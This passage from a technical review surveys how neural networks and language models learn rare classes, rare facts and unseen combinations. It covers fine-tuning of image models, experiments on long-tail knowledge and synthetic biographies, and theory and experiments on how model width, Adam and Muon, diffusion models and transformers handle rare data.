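which compares how likely the features x are among the class's training images and among its new images. The usual correction for class frequency assumes that ζ_j is 1. Full fine-tuning separated the classes well, but it also changed the distances between the features within tail classes, so the few training images were no longer distributed like new images of the same class. Correcting for this would require knowing how new images are distributed, which a handful of examples cannot reveal. With light fine-tuning, the two distributions stayed similar and the classes separated about as well.

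How many weights were trained mattered more than which ones. Training an arbitrary 0.1% of the weights in each matrix already gave a large improvement, and results worsened as the share grew well beyond 2%. Starting each class's weight vector in the classifier from CLIP's text vector for the class name gave 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet-LT's tail classes, compared with 63.2% for random starting weights. The difference was only half a point on head classes, because they have enough images to correct a poor start.

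iNaturalist 2018 is a harder test of rare classes, because zero-shot CLIP can tell broad groups of organisms apart but performs poorly on individual species. After light fine-tuning, accuracy was 80.4% overall and 82.2% on tail species. The features needed to distinguish these species were evidently available or easy to adapt, even though CLIP could not connect them to the species' names. Training on the whole dataset, including its better-documented species, supplied that connection.

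### Facts and the number of documents

Knowing other examples helps less with facts than with object classes. Someone who can recognise many kinds of beetle will learn to recognise a new kind more easily, but knowing where many poets were born gives little help with another poet's birthplace.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a language model's accuracy on factual questions depends on its pretraining text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. These counts are approximate, because of 300 such documents they checked, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

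BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the questions about rare facts were not simply harder.

To test whether relevant documents in the training data improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once on a full web dataset and once on the same dataset without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It made little difference to questions with few, because the first model had mostly got those wrong. The experiment is good evidence that repetition in the data produces accurate answers, but weaker evidence about what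 one or two documents contribute.

They also extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times as many weights as the largest BLOOM model has. They assumed that only size would change, but later models also differ in their data and training.

Recent small language models still do worse on rare facts and rare words. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests nanochat, a small model with public pretraining data, and reports that accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in 51 or more documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1 to 5. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests grammar and meaning in models trained on 10 million to 100 million words, and finds that performance drops sharply from frequent to rare words. Models of the same size handled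 rare words better when they were trained on more text.

### The celebrity experiment

When a model is trained on web text, it is hard to tell whether it learned a fact from a biography or saw the same question and answer elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and writing each a six-sentence biography with their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

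With one biography per person, and its sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the network's internal features at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, a classifier could predict the employer with only 1% to 2% accuracy until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The network had tied the employer to the whole preceding text, including the birth date and the university, instead of to the person. A question gives only the person's name, so the model could not retrieve the stored fact. When the wording and order varied, the person's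 name was the most reliable clue to what followed, and the classifiers could predict nearly all the facts right after it.

To test transfer, Allen-Zhu and Li added a separate group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reshuffled biographies. The original people, now the "minority group", kept a single biography each, with its sentences in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained the model on both groups and fine-tuned it on questions about celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the minority group was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% for a model trained without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by a language model, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

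The minority group's own pretraining text had not changed. The celebrities' varied biographies favour storing facts with the person's name, and the same weights process every biography, so the network presumably stores other people's facts the same way. The classifiers support this explanation, since they could predict minority facts much earlier in the text when the celebrities were included.

The two groups' texts have to be similar in form for the full benefit. Accuracy still improved, but by less, when the minority biographies kept a fixed sentence order while the celebrities' were shuffled, or when they repeated the full name in every sentence while the celebrities' gave it once. Replacing the celebrity biographies with ordinary books and Wikipedia articles did not solve the problem, although it taught the model more English.

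The minority facts are rare in that each comes from a single biography, but in the basic experiment the model went through that biography 540 times, so it had ample opportunity to store the text. Including the celebrities' biographies made stored facts easier to retrieve, which does not imply that a model would store a fact it meets only once in a large web dataset. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewording rare but important documents before pretraining, which a small language model can do without knowing the facts.

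### Rare facts in the models of 2026

Large models now store many more rare facts, but still have trouble retrieving them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it in the original passage. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, when asked about the Oasis concert at the Boardwalk club, the model had to name the club given the band and the band given the club.

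The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| | Popular pages (%) | Rare pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9 | 83.4 |

When answering without thinking, the model therefore stored and recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. Most of this gap came from recall, as in the other leading models. By contrast, missing facts were still a serious problem in the Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model failed to store 85% of all the facts and the largest 23%.

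The pattern resembles the results of the biography experiments, in which a model could recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. Popular facts probably appear on the web in more forms than rare ones, which would make them easier for a model to recall when asked a new question. But Calderon and colleagues had no access to the training data, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears there. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when selecting training text, so even its least visited pages may be better represented than most of the web.

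Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rarer facts by starting from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. They wrote 1,094 questions on which sources disagree and tested 32 models without search. The best, Kimi K3, gave both documented answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one to 45.3%. It failed on 2.4%, either by giving neither answer or by including a wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both answers to 45.0% and failed on 2.8%.

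Within the Qwen3.5 family, failures fell from 81.4% for the model with 2 billion weights to 8.5% for the one with 397 billion, but responses giving only one answer rose from 17.0% to 59.2%. The number of documents supporting the less common answer, counted in a public web dataset, was the better predictor of whether a model gave both. An increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a 15.1-point rise in complete answers. These are only associations, since the models' actual training data may differ from that dataset.

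Some questions concern well-known subjects. One asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which most sources give as 26 August 1910 and a few as 27 August. Only the second date is rare, and a model that omits it may have learned the better-supported one. The low failure rates therefore do not measure accuracy on obscure facts. The results by field suggest that less documented subjects remain harder. Averaged over all the models, the share of complete answers ranged from 38.7% for people, organisations and events to 6.2% for consumer products and services.

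*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the wider literature and likewise finds that average performance has improved with scale, but failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist.

### What can be borrowed from common cases

Training on celebrities' biographies gives a model a way of storing a birth city with a name, but the model can learn a particular person's city only from that person's own biography. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's birth city at random from 200 cities, independently of everyone else's. However many celebrities' biographies a model is trained on, it can therefore do no better than a one in 200 guess for a person whose biography it has never seen.

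Models can transfer a visual feature from one object to another when it looks similar on both. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of colour. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", since they tend to leave out what is obvious, but models still recognise yellow bananas because they have learned "yellow" and "banana" from many other captions. The word "before" does not transfer this way, because a scene before a game looks very different from a scene before an exam.

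Real facts are less independent of one another than those in the invented biographies, so a model can sometimes infer one that it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered only about 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had apparently not stored, and some of those may be stored facts that the test missed.

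A language model can use a fact that is absent from its weights if the fact is supplied in its input. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, with the largest gains on rare facts. The models had learned from common text how to find an answer in a paragraph, and they could do this just as well when the paragraph was about something obscure. The gains were also largest on rare facts when an ordinary search program chose the paragraphs, although the program was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for those facts.

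## Why rare features are learned late or lost, 2024–2026

Large language models store many more rare facts than small ones, only partly because they have more capacity. A network that could represent a rare feature may still not learn it, either because training uses the available width for more common features or because later updates undo what the network learned from a rare example. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also affects how quickly a network learns from rare examples.

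### Which features a small model keeps

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mixture of simple prediction tasks. Task k makes up a share π_k of the training examples. Its targets depend on several features, each a direction in the input space, and feature j accounts for an amount λ_kj of the targets' variance. A network of width N compresses each input into N numbers, which all the tasks share. A separate linear layer for each task then predicts that task's targets from those numbers.

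The utility of a feature is the frequency of its task times the variance it explains:

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

The network's average loss is the total utility of the features it leaves out. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task supplies 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%. In both tasks the features explain variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. In order of utility, the features are:

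| Place | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 keeps nothing of the rare task. A network of width 5 keeps the rare task's first feature, which explains about 61% of the variance in that task. The second feature has a utility of only 0.0125, so the network needs a width of 10 to keep it.

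The network of width 4 could represent the rare feature instead of the common task's fourth feature, but this would raise the average loss by about 0.009, so training favours the common feature. The order would reverse if the rare task made up 6% of the examples instead of 5%, because its first feature would then have a utility of 0.060, just above the 0.059 of the common task's fourth. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a rare task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

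Huang and colleagues tested the theorem on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the prediction. In the simplest version, every task had a single feature, so a network should need width k to learn the kth most common task. The results agreed with this as closely as the tested widths could show. Longer training did not make up for too little width. When they extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the loss on the tasks that did not fit in the network stayed near that of a model that always predicts the average.

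The tasks in these mixtures share no features, so the rare tasks cannot benefit from features learned for the others. If two tasks relied on the same direction, its utility would be the sum of its utilities in both, and the model would learn it for the rare task as early as for the common one. This happens in the 2022 model of food words, where rare sentences use the same concepts as common ones. The competition for width therefore mainly affects features that only rare tasks need.

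### How common tasks erase rare ones

A network also has to retain what it learns from a rare example until the next one arrives. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one unit and two tasks, whose features are at right angles. Let θ be the angle between the unit's direction and the common task's feature. A training step on the rare task increases θ, and a step on the common task reduces it. If θ starts small and the learning rate is η, then after G steps on the common task

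θ after G steps ≈ e^(−2ηG) × θ at the start

With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the progress on the rare task remains after 10 steps on the common task, about 14% after 100, and almost none after 500. In a simulation with a second unit added, where one example in ten came from the rare task, each unit specialised in one task and the network learned both.

Larger networks can also reduce this interference by learning the common tasks more completely. Let δ be the part of the common tasks' signal that the network does not yet explain, with each task weighted by its frequency. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most

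2 × √(μ₁ × δ)

where μ₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features. Cutting the unexplained signal to a hundredth therefore lowers this limit to a tenth. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, they hardly change its weights, and progress on a rare task can accumulate.

To measure retention separately from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. The gap mattered, especially in narrow networks, which learned some of the rare feature from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough to build on. The theorem about utility does not explain this effect, because the utilities and the total number of rare examples stayed the same.

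### Rare tasks in language-model pretraining

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in OLMo, a family of openly available language models. They trained versions with nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They inserted examples of tasks that were very unlikely to occur in this text already.

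Each task used 100 words picked at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these words followed by one of two label words, which showed whether the first value was smaller. In the addition task, the third word was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two values, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing, so memorising the training pairs was not enough to do well on the test.

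The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks at much lower frequencies than small ones, and their accuracy on the test pairs rose too. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies solved new pairs.

In one model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that encoded the order of the 100 words. When they replaced a word's position along this direction with another word's, the model's answer changed as expected in 96% of cases. The model had therefore learned a feature that works for any pair of words.

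The effect of model size depended on how frequent the comparison examples were. With about 10 to 100 of them per batch, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on the task at the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models needed less data to get there. With one per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones at first, then stopped improving one after another, at different levels of loss. At this frequency, larger models also reached a lower task loss than smaller ones for the same amount of computation.

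In the retention test, Huang and colleagues again kept the total frequency fixed but varied the gaps between insertions. They inserted one example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones raised the loss on the task.

They also measured interference in the first-layer units that matter most for the comparison task, using the cosine between the gradient from the ordinary text in a batch and the gradient from the task. A cosine of zero means that the ordinary text does not move these units along the task's direction. The average was 0.00008 (standard deviation 0.02) in the 1-billion-weight model and 0.10 (standard deviation 0.09) in the 20-million-weight model. Ordinary text therefore disturbs the small model's task units much more. But a positive cosine means that the disturbance helped the task on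 average, so this measurement alone does not show that ordinary text erased what the model had learned. The retention tests are better evidence of that.

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their account fully explains why size helps. Larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example. The experiments did not include models with more than 4 billion weights or models trained for unusually long on their data. The inserted tasks were about as frequent as tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and the results might differ for much rarer tasks. Both tasks were also artificial and used random words, so a model could transfer little to them from the rest of the text.

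### Gradient descent and Adam

Language models predict each next word or word part from tens of thousands of possibilities, most of them rare. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and sorted the words into groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, made progress on every group, while stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of rare words.

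They explain the difference with a simplified problem in which each class k has frequency π_k and a single weight w_k, whose best value is 0. The average loss is the sum of π_k × w_k²/2 over the classes, so the gradient for w_k is π_k × w_k. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α,

w_k = (1 − α × π_k)^t × starting value

Suppose one class makes up 10% of the data and another 0.01%. A step size of 10 brings the common class's weight to 0 in a single step, but shrinks the rare class's weight by only 0.1% per step, so halving it takes about 700 steps. The step size cannot exceed 20, because the common class's weight would then overshoot by more at each step.

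Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In its simplest form this is sign descent, which uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The frequency cancels:

π_k × w_k / |π_k × w_k| = +1 or −1

If both weights start at 1 and move by 0.01 per step, both reach 0 after 100 steps.

Kunstner and colleagues also proved how fast the loss on each class falls when a classifier is trained with very small steps and each class has one input, unrelated to the others. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k after time t is proportional to 1/(π_k × t), where π_k is the class's frequency, so a class that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

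The effect also appears in image classification. Kunstner and colleagues took MNIST, which has about 5,000 images per class, and added some 10,000 new classes with five images each. They made each new class by copying existing images and adding a distinct barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both the old and new classes. The difference remained when every step used the whole training set, so the absence of rare classes from many batches does not explain it. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent.

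Most of these results concern training loss, although the GPT-2 model showed a similar pattern on new text. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage. Imbalance alone is not enough to slow gradient descent. If all the training examples are nearly at right angles, the network learns each one independently and class size makes no difference. But such examples also lack the similarity that would let a common class help a rare one.

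### Muon and rare associations

Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon, an optimiser from 2024, adjusts a whole weight matrix at once. Muon uses the singular value decomposition to split the gradient matrix into perpendicular components and gives them all the same strength.

A matrix W that stores facts shows what this does for rare ones. Let v_i be the vector for a country and u_i the vector for its capital. The score for the correct capital is u_i · W v_i. If W starts at zero, the gradient step is approximately proportional to

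p₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + p₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where p_i is the frequency of fact i. When the vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles, one step of gradient descent gives fact i a score proportional to p_i. A fact in 10% of the examples gets a score a thousand times as high as one in 0.01%. The frequencies are also the strengths of the components, so Muon removes them and every fact gets the same score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested this on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. The number of times each person appeared in training followed a power law. They trained a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about these people. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people whether it was trained with gradient descent, Adam or Muon. On rare people, gradient descent gave the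 worst results, and the model learned substantially faster and more evenly with Muon than with Adam.

Most of Muon's gain over Adam came from using it on the feed-forward layers and the attention weights that carry content from one word to another. Earlier studies had identified these parts as the network's store of facts. On ordinary web text, validation loss was 3.92 with Adam, 3.57 with Muon in all the attention and feed-forward layers, and 3.59 with Muon in only these parts.

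Wang and colleagues also proved that one step of Muon learns all facts almost equally well when their vectors are at right angles. Adam can learn them just as evenly or learn some much less well than others, depending on which coordinates the vectors use.

There cannot be more perpendicular vectors than dimensions, so this proof covers relatively few facts. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, use random vectors instead, which allows many more facts than dimensions. The frequency of the ith most common fact is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1. In d dimensions and with a large enough batch, one step stores about this many of the most common facts, leaving out constants and logarithms:

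- gradient descent: d^(1/(2a))
- Muon: d^(1 + 1/(2a))

For d = 1,000 and a = 1.5, that is 10 facts for gradient descent and 10,000 for Muon.

With a batch of B examples, neither Muon nor gradient descent can reliably store more than about B^(1/a) facts in one step, because rarer facts seldom appear in the batch. In this example, Muon needs a batch of about a million to reach its full advantage. That advantage is also mainly limited to early training. In a simplified analysis of many steps, gradient descent takes three steps to store 1,000 facts, while Muon stores more than that in one. After that, both approach the same final capacity at similar speed.

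Results on images are similar. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones. Muon had higher accuracy on rare classes than either gradient descent with normalised steps or a form of sign descent, especially early in training, and about the same accuracy on common classes. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that, in a linear model, gradient descent learns the strongest components of the data first, while a simplified Muon learns all components at the same rate until each is fully learned. Both methods reach the same solution, so Muon's advantage in this model depends on stopping early.

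### Adam's bias against rare tokens

A model can learn rare words faster and still give them the wrong final probabilities. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that training with Adam and similar optimisers tends to leave these probabilities too low.

The gradient pushes a rare token's score down a little in each batch that lacks the token and up much more in a batch that contains it. Gradient descent adds these pushes, which balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam shrinks the upward push most, because it divides each push by a running average of gradient size, which is largest just after the token has appeared. As the average declines during the long gap before the token's next appearance, the downward pushes become relatively stronger.

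Kar solved this exactly for RMSProp, a version of Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals. Let κ be the number of steps between appearances times 1 − β₂, where β₂ controls how slowly the running average changes. For long intervals,

final probability / true frequency ≈ κ / (2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1))

This ratio is about 0.98 when κ is 0.1, 0.77 when κ is 1 and 0.03 when κ is 10. A lower learning rate slows the approach to the biased value but does not change that value. The bias can be much worse when the intervals are irregular. In one simulation with κ near 5, the probability was about 3% of the true frequency, whereas the formula gives 22%.

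With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 80,000. Language models usually train on much larger batches. The OLMo runs on the comparison task used about 4.2 million tokens per batch, and at that size, by the same formula, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 84 million. The bias is therefore likely to matter most when batches are small. Muon does not normally remove it, because developers usually train the inner layers with Muon and the output layer with a form of Adam.

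### The order of learning in generative models

A generative model can learn a rare pattern and still not produce it often enough. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) asked which training examples such a model copies first. It might first copy outliers, because they account for most of the remaining error once it has learned the general patterns, or examples made of common parts, because it has trained on each part more often.

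They trained diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on strings from an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into two others by one of four rules, and this repeats until the string has 16 symbols. At one level of the grammar, some rules were much more common than others. The training set had 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones.

The models first learned to generate new strings that obeyed the grammar, and later began to copy training strings. On average, they copied strings made with common rules sooner than strings made with rarer ones, even though every string occurred only once in the training set. The models took longer to memorise training sets with longer tails.

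Before most of the copying began, the models went through a phase of using the most common rule too often and rare rules too little. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the result "slop". This phase usually began after the loss on new data had started to rise, so stopping training when the loss starts to rise can avoid it, but the two may start close together.

They found the same order on 10,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, estimating rarity from 40 attributes such as baldness and lipstick. Faces with common combinations of attributes appeared in the output earlier than faces with unusual combinations. The models also went through the phase of overproducing common features, which lasted longer in a model with 63 million weights than in one with 109 million.

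These experiments count a training example as memorised when it first appears in a large sample of the model's output, so an example that the model has stored but seldom generates would count as memorised late. Studies of language models, by contrast, have found that rare texts are overrepresented among memorised texts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether models that predict the next word memorise examples in the same order as the models in their experiments.

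*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (Yamada and Sugiyama, 2026) studied next-token models that generate graphs, such as molecules written as a list of atoms and bonds. It compared how often small patterns occur in the training graphs and in 1,024 generated graphs. On five small datasets, the models missed at most 0.8% of the common and mid-frequency patterns, weighted by frequency, but between 13.5% and 22.0% of the rarest tenth.

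The comparison covers only patterns that occur in at least 10% of the graphs, so even the rarest are fairly common. A pattern counts as missing if its share among the generated graphs drops below 10%. With 1,024 graphs, chance alone typically moves a share of 10% by about one percentage point, enough to push many borderline patterns below the cut-off. Part of the reported deficit may therefore come from the measurement.

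Yamada and Sugiyama compared how frequently patterns appeared in training and generated graphs, using a set of 3.75 million molecules. The correlation between the two frequency rankings was 0.98 overall but only about 0.41 for the rarest patterns. Increasing the model's size from 10.5 million to 451 million weights never raised the correlation for the rarest patterns above about 0.43. However, that correlation varied by about 0.22 depending on which training graphs they used for the comparison, so a moderate benefit from size would have been hard to detect.

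## New combinations and unseen parts, 2022–2026

Many rare inputs have no training example. Some are new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training, and others contain a part that never appeared. In the 2022 model of food words, even perfect features would not be enough to classify a sentence from a sequence with no training sentences, because the model assigns sequences to classes at random. Real tasks are often less arbitrary, and the right answer for a new combination may follow from its parts.

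### Learning a feature from one example

In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, the correct output is a weighted sum of an input's features. Feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the others, and has the value +1 or −1 when active. The frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to 1/i^α, and an input has about s active features on average. There are many more features (d) than training examples (n).

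The learner can find the exact weight of a feature that occurs only once. Most training examples contain only common features, and these examples determine the common weights. If an example contains one rare feature, the learner can find that feature's weight from what is left of the output after subtracting the common features' contributions. Suppose two common features have weights 2 and 3. If an example has both of them and a rare feature, all at +1, and its output is 9, the rare feature's weight must be 9 − 2 − 3 = 4.

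This does not work for two rare features that occur only in the same example. If their true weights are 1 and 5, the example determines only their sum, 6. The learner uses the smallest weights that fit, so it gives each feature a weight of 3, and its prediction for a new input with only one of them is off by 2. Zhou and colleagues proved that such cases are uncommon when α is above 1, because most examples then contain at most one rare feature. With enough data and no noise, the learner finds the exact weights of all but a small share of the features that occurred in training.

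The learner can then combine these features correctly even if they never occurred together. The average squared error on such combinations is at most of order

s × (ln² d / (n × s))^(1 − 1/α)

which is also the bound for ordinary test inputs. The remaining error comes from other features in the input, mainly those that never occurred in training. Leaving out logarithms, cutting this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data when α is 2 and a thousand times as much when α is 1.5.

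Noise in the training outputs matters more for rare features because it does not average out over many examples. If the noise has variance σ² and rare feature j occurred in m_j training examples, including it in a combination adds at most about σ² × ln d / m_j to the error. These amounts are summed, so two features that each occurred once can add twice as much error as one. The proof for noisy data requires a steeper power law, with α above 2. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the error on rare features was roughly proportional to the noise level for most values of α. The error was larger when α was 1, where rare features occurred together more often.

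### Combining rare images

The linear model receives features that are already separated. To test whether networks can also combine rare parts of images, Zhou and colleagues trained them to predict the sum of three handwritten MNIST digits. Low digits were common and high ones rare, with 0 appearing 77,435 times in the 32,000 training examples and 8 appearing 955 times. Every test example contained at least one 9, mostly in combinations absent from training.

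Three of the networks passed each picture separately through a ResNet-18, then combined the results by addition, with a linear layer or with a two-layer network. A fourth network treated the three pictures as the colour channels of a single image, so its first layer mixed them. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of 9s in training from about 100 to 550. Across that range, the test loss was roughly 0.5 to 2.3 for the networks that processed the pictures separately and roughly 10 to 18 for the one that mixed them.

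They also tested much rarer parts. They took ten images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, labelled them 0 to 9, and put each into exactly one training example. Each test example paired two of these images that had never appeared together. The table gives the test loss with and without strong weight decay, which makes memorising single examples harder.

| How the network combines the pictures | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
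|---|---|---|
| Separately, then adds | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

If this loss is the squared error, as in the linear model, the networks that read the pictures separately were typically off by about 0.4 without weight decay, and the network that mixed them was off by almost 5.

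Nothing else in the training set reveals the label of an Omniglot character, so the networks had to memorise it. Weight decay raised the training loss only to between 0.02 and 0.05, but this average is not very informative about the rare characters, which appear in at most ten of the thousands of training examples. Strong weight decay also affects what else a network learns, so the experiment does not isolate memorisation.

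The difference between architectures is clearer. A network that reads each picture separately has to assign a value to the rare character, much as the linear learner does. A network that mixes the pictures can fit the same training example using a pattern across several pictures, and that pattern may disappear when the character has different neighbours. Without weight decay, the mixing network's training loss was only 0.0023, so its good fit to the training data did not show that it could handle new combinations.

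Reading the pictures separately requires the designer to know that the input consists of three pictures, much as the shared word encoder in the 2022 experiments relied on prior knowledge of the task. Objects in an ordinary photograph overlap and are not split into separate channels. The Omniglot test also reused the training images, so it did not test whether the networks could recognise a new drawing of a rare character. The test with 9s used new drawings, but the networks had trained on at least about 100 examples of that digit.

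Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can also harm composition. A learner that memorises a wrong label for a rare part will make an error in every combination that contains that part.

### Parts that never occurred in training

Combining parts requires knowing something about each part. With one-hot encoding, ordinary training teaches a network nothing about the meaning of a word that never occurred. The first layer multiplies the one-hot vector by a table of weights, in which each word v has its own column w_v. Let x_i,v be 1 if training example i contains the word and 0 if it does not, and let δ_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Then

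gradient for w_v = Σᵢ x_i,v × δ_i

If the word never occurs, every term in its column's gradient is zero, and the column keeps its random starting values. Weight decay can only shrink them. If it removes 0.01% per step, 37% of the column's length is left after 10,000 steps. Adam and Muon do not help, because neither updates a column whose gradient is always zero.

Some language models use the same vectors for input and output. In these models, an unseen word's vector still changes during training, because the word is a wrong answer in every example and training keeps lowering its score. But the vectors of all unseen words change in much the same way, so this does not help the model tell a vegetable from a meat.

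Language models usually split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that occurred in training. The word is then a new combination of known parts, although those parts may give little information about its meaning.

### Relations between unseen symbols

Some tasks depend only on how symbols relate to each other, not on what they mean. Someone who has never seen C or D can still tell that "CC" repeats a symbol and "CD" does not. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks of this kind. Templates such as "αα" and "αβ" have fixed labels, and the test replaces α and β with symbols absent from training. Another example is a short program whose output does not depend on its variable names.

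They proved that fully connected networks trained by gradient descent or Adam fail at such tasks. The weights for unseen symbols are random and training treats these symbols all alike, so the output, averaged over the random starting weights, is the same for every input made entirely of unseen symbols. Suppose "αα" has the label +1 and "αβ" the label −1. Whatever the average output is, the expected squared error is at least 1 for at least one of "CC" and "CD", which is no better than always answering 0. More training data does not help.

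Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do better because their attention layers compare the vectors of different symbols in the same input. Even random vectors are useful here because, in a space with many dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has an inner product of 1 with itself and close to 0 with another random vector. The table of inner products for "CC" therefore contains only ones, while the table for "CD" has ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. "AA" and "AB" give the same two tables, so a rule learned from A and B also works for C and D.

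For tasks with numerical labels and a finite set of templates that never match the same input, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error of a very wide one-layer transformer on unseen symbols is at most

C × √(log(1/δ)/n) + C × √(1/ρ)

where C is a constant, n is the number of training examples and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. The diversity ρ is one divided by the share of examples that contain the most common substituted symbol. If every example uses two of 1,000 equally common names, each name is in 1/500 of the examples, so ρ is 500 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.04. If one name is in half of the examples, ρ is 2 and √(1/ρ) is 0.71. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when a few symbols dominate the training data.

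This proof covers a network in which only the last layer is trained and the others keep their random starting values, so the features are fixed. It doesn't conflict with the 2022 theorem, which covers tasks that each group the words differently. Whether two symbols are identical doesn't depend on the task, so this comparison can be built into an architecture in advance.

In practice, transformers needed surprisingly many examples to learn even simple templates. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reduced the number needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks by adding one trainable number to each attention head (a unit that makes one set of comparisons). This change makes plain inner products between symbols easier to use.

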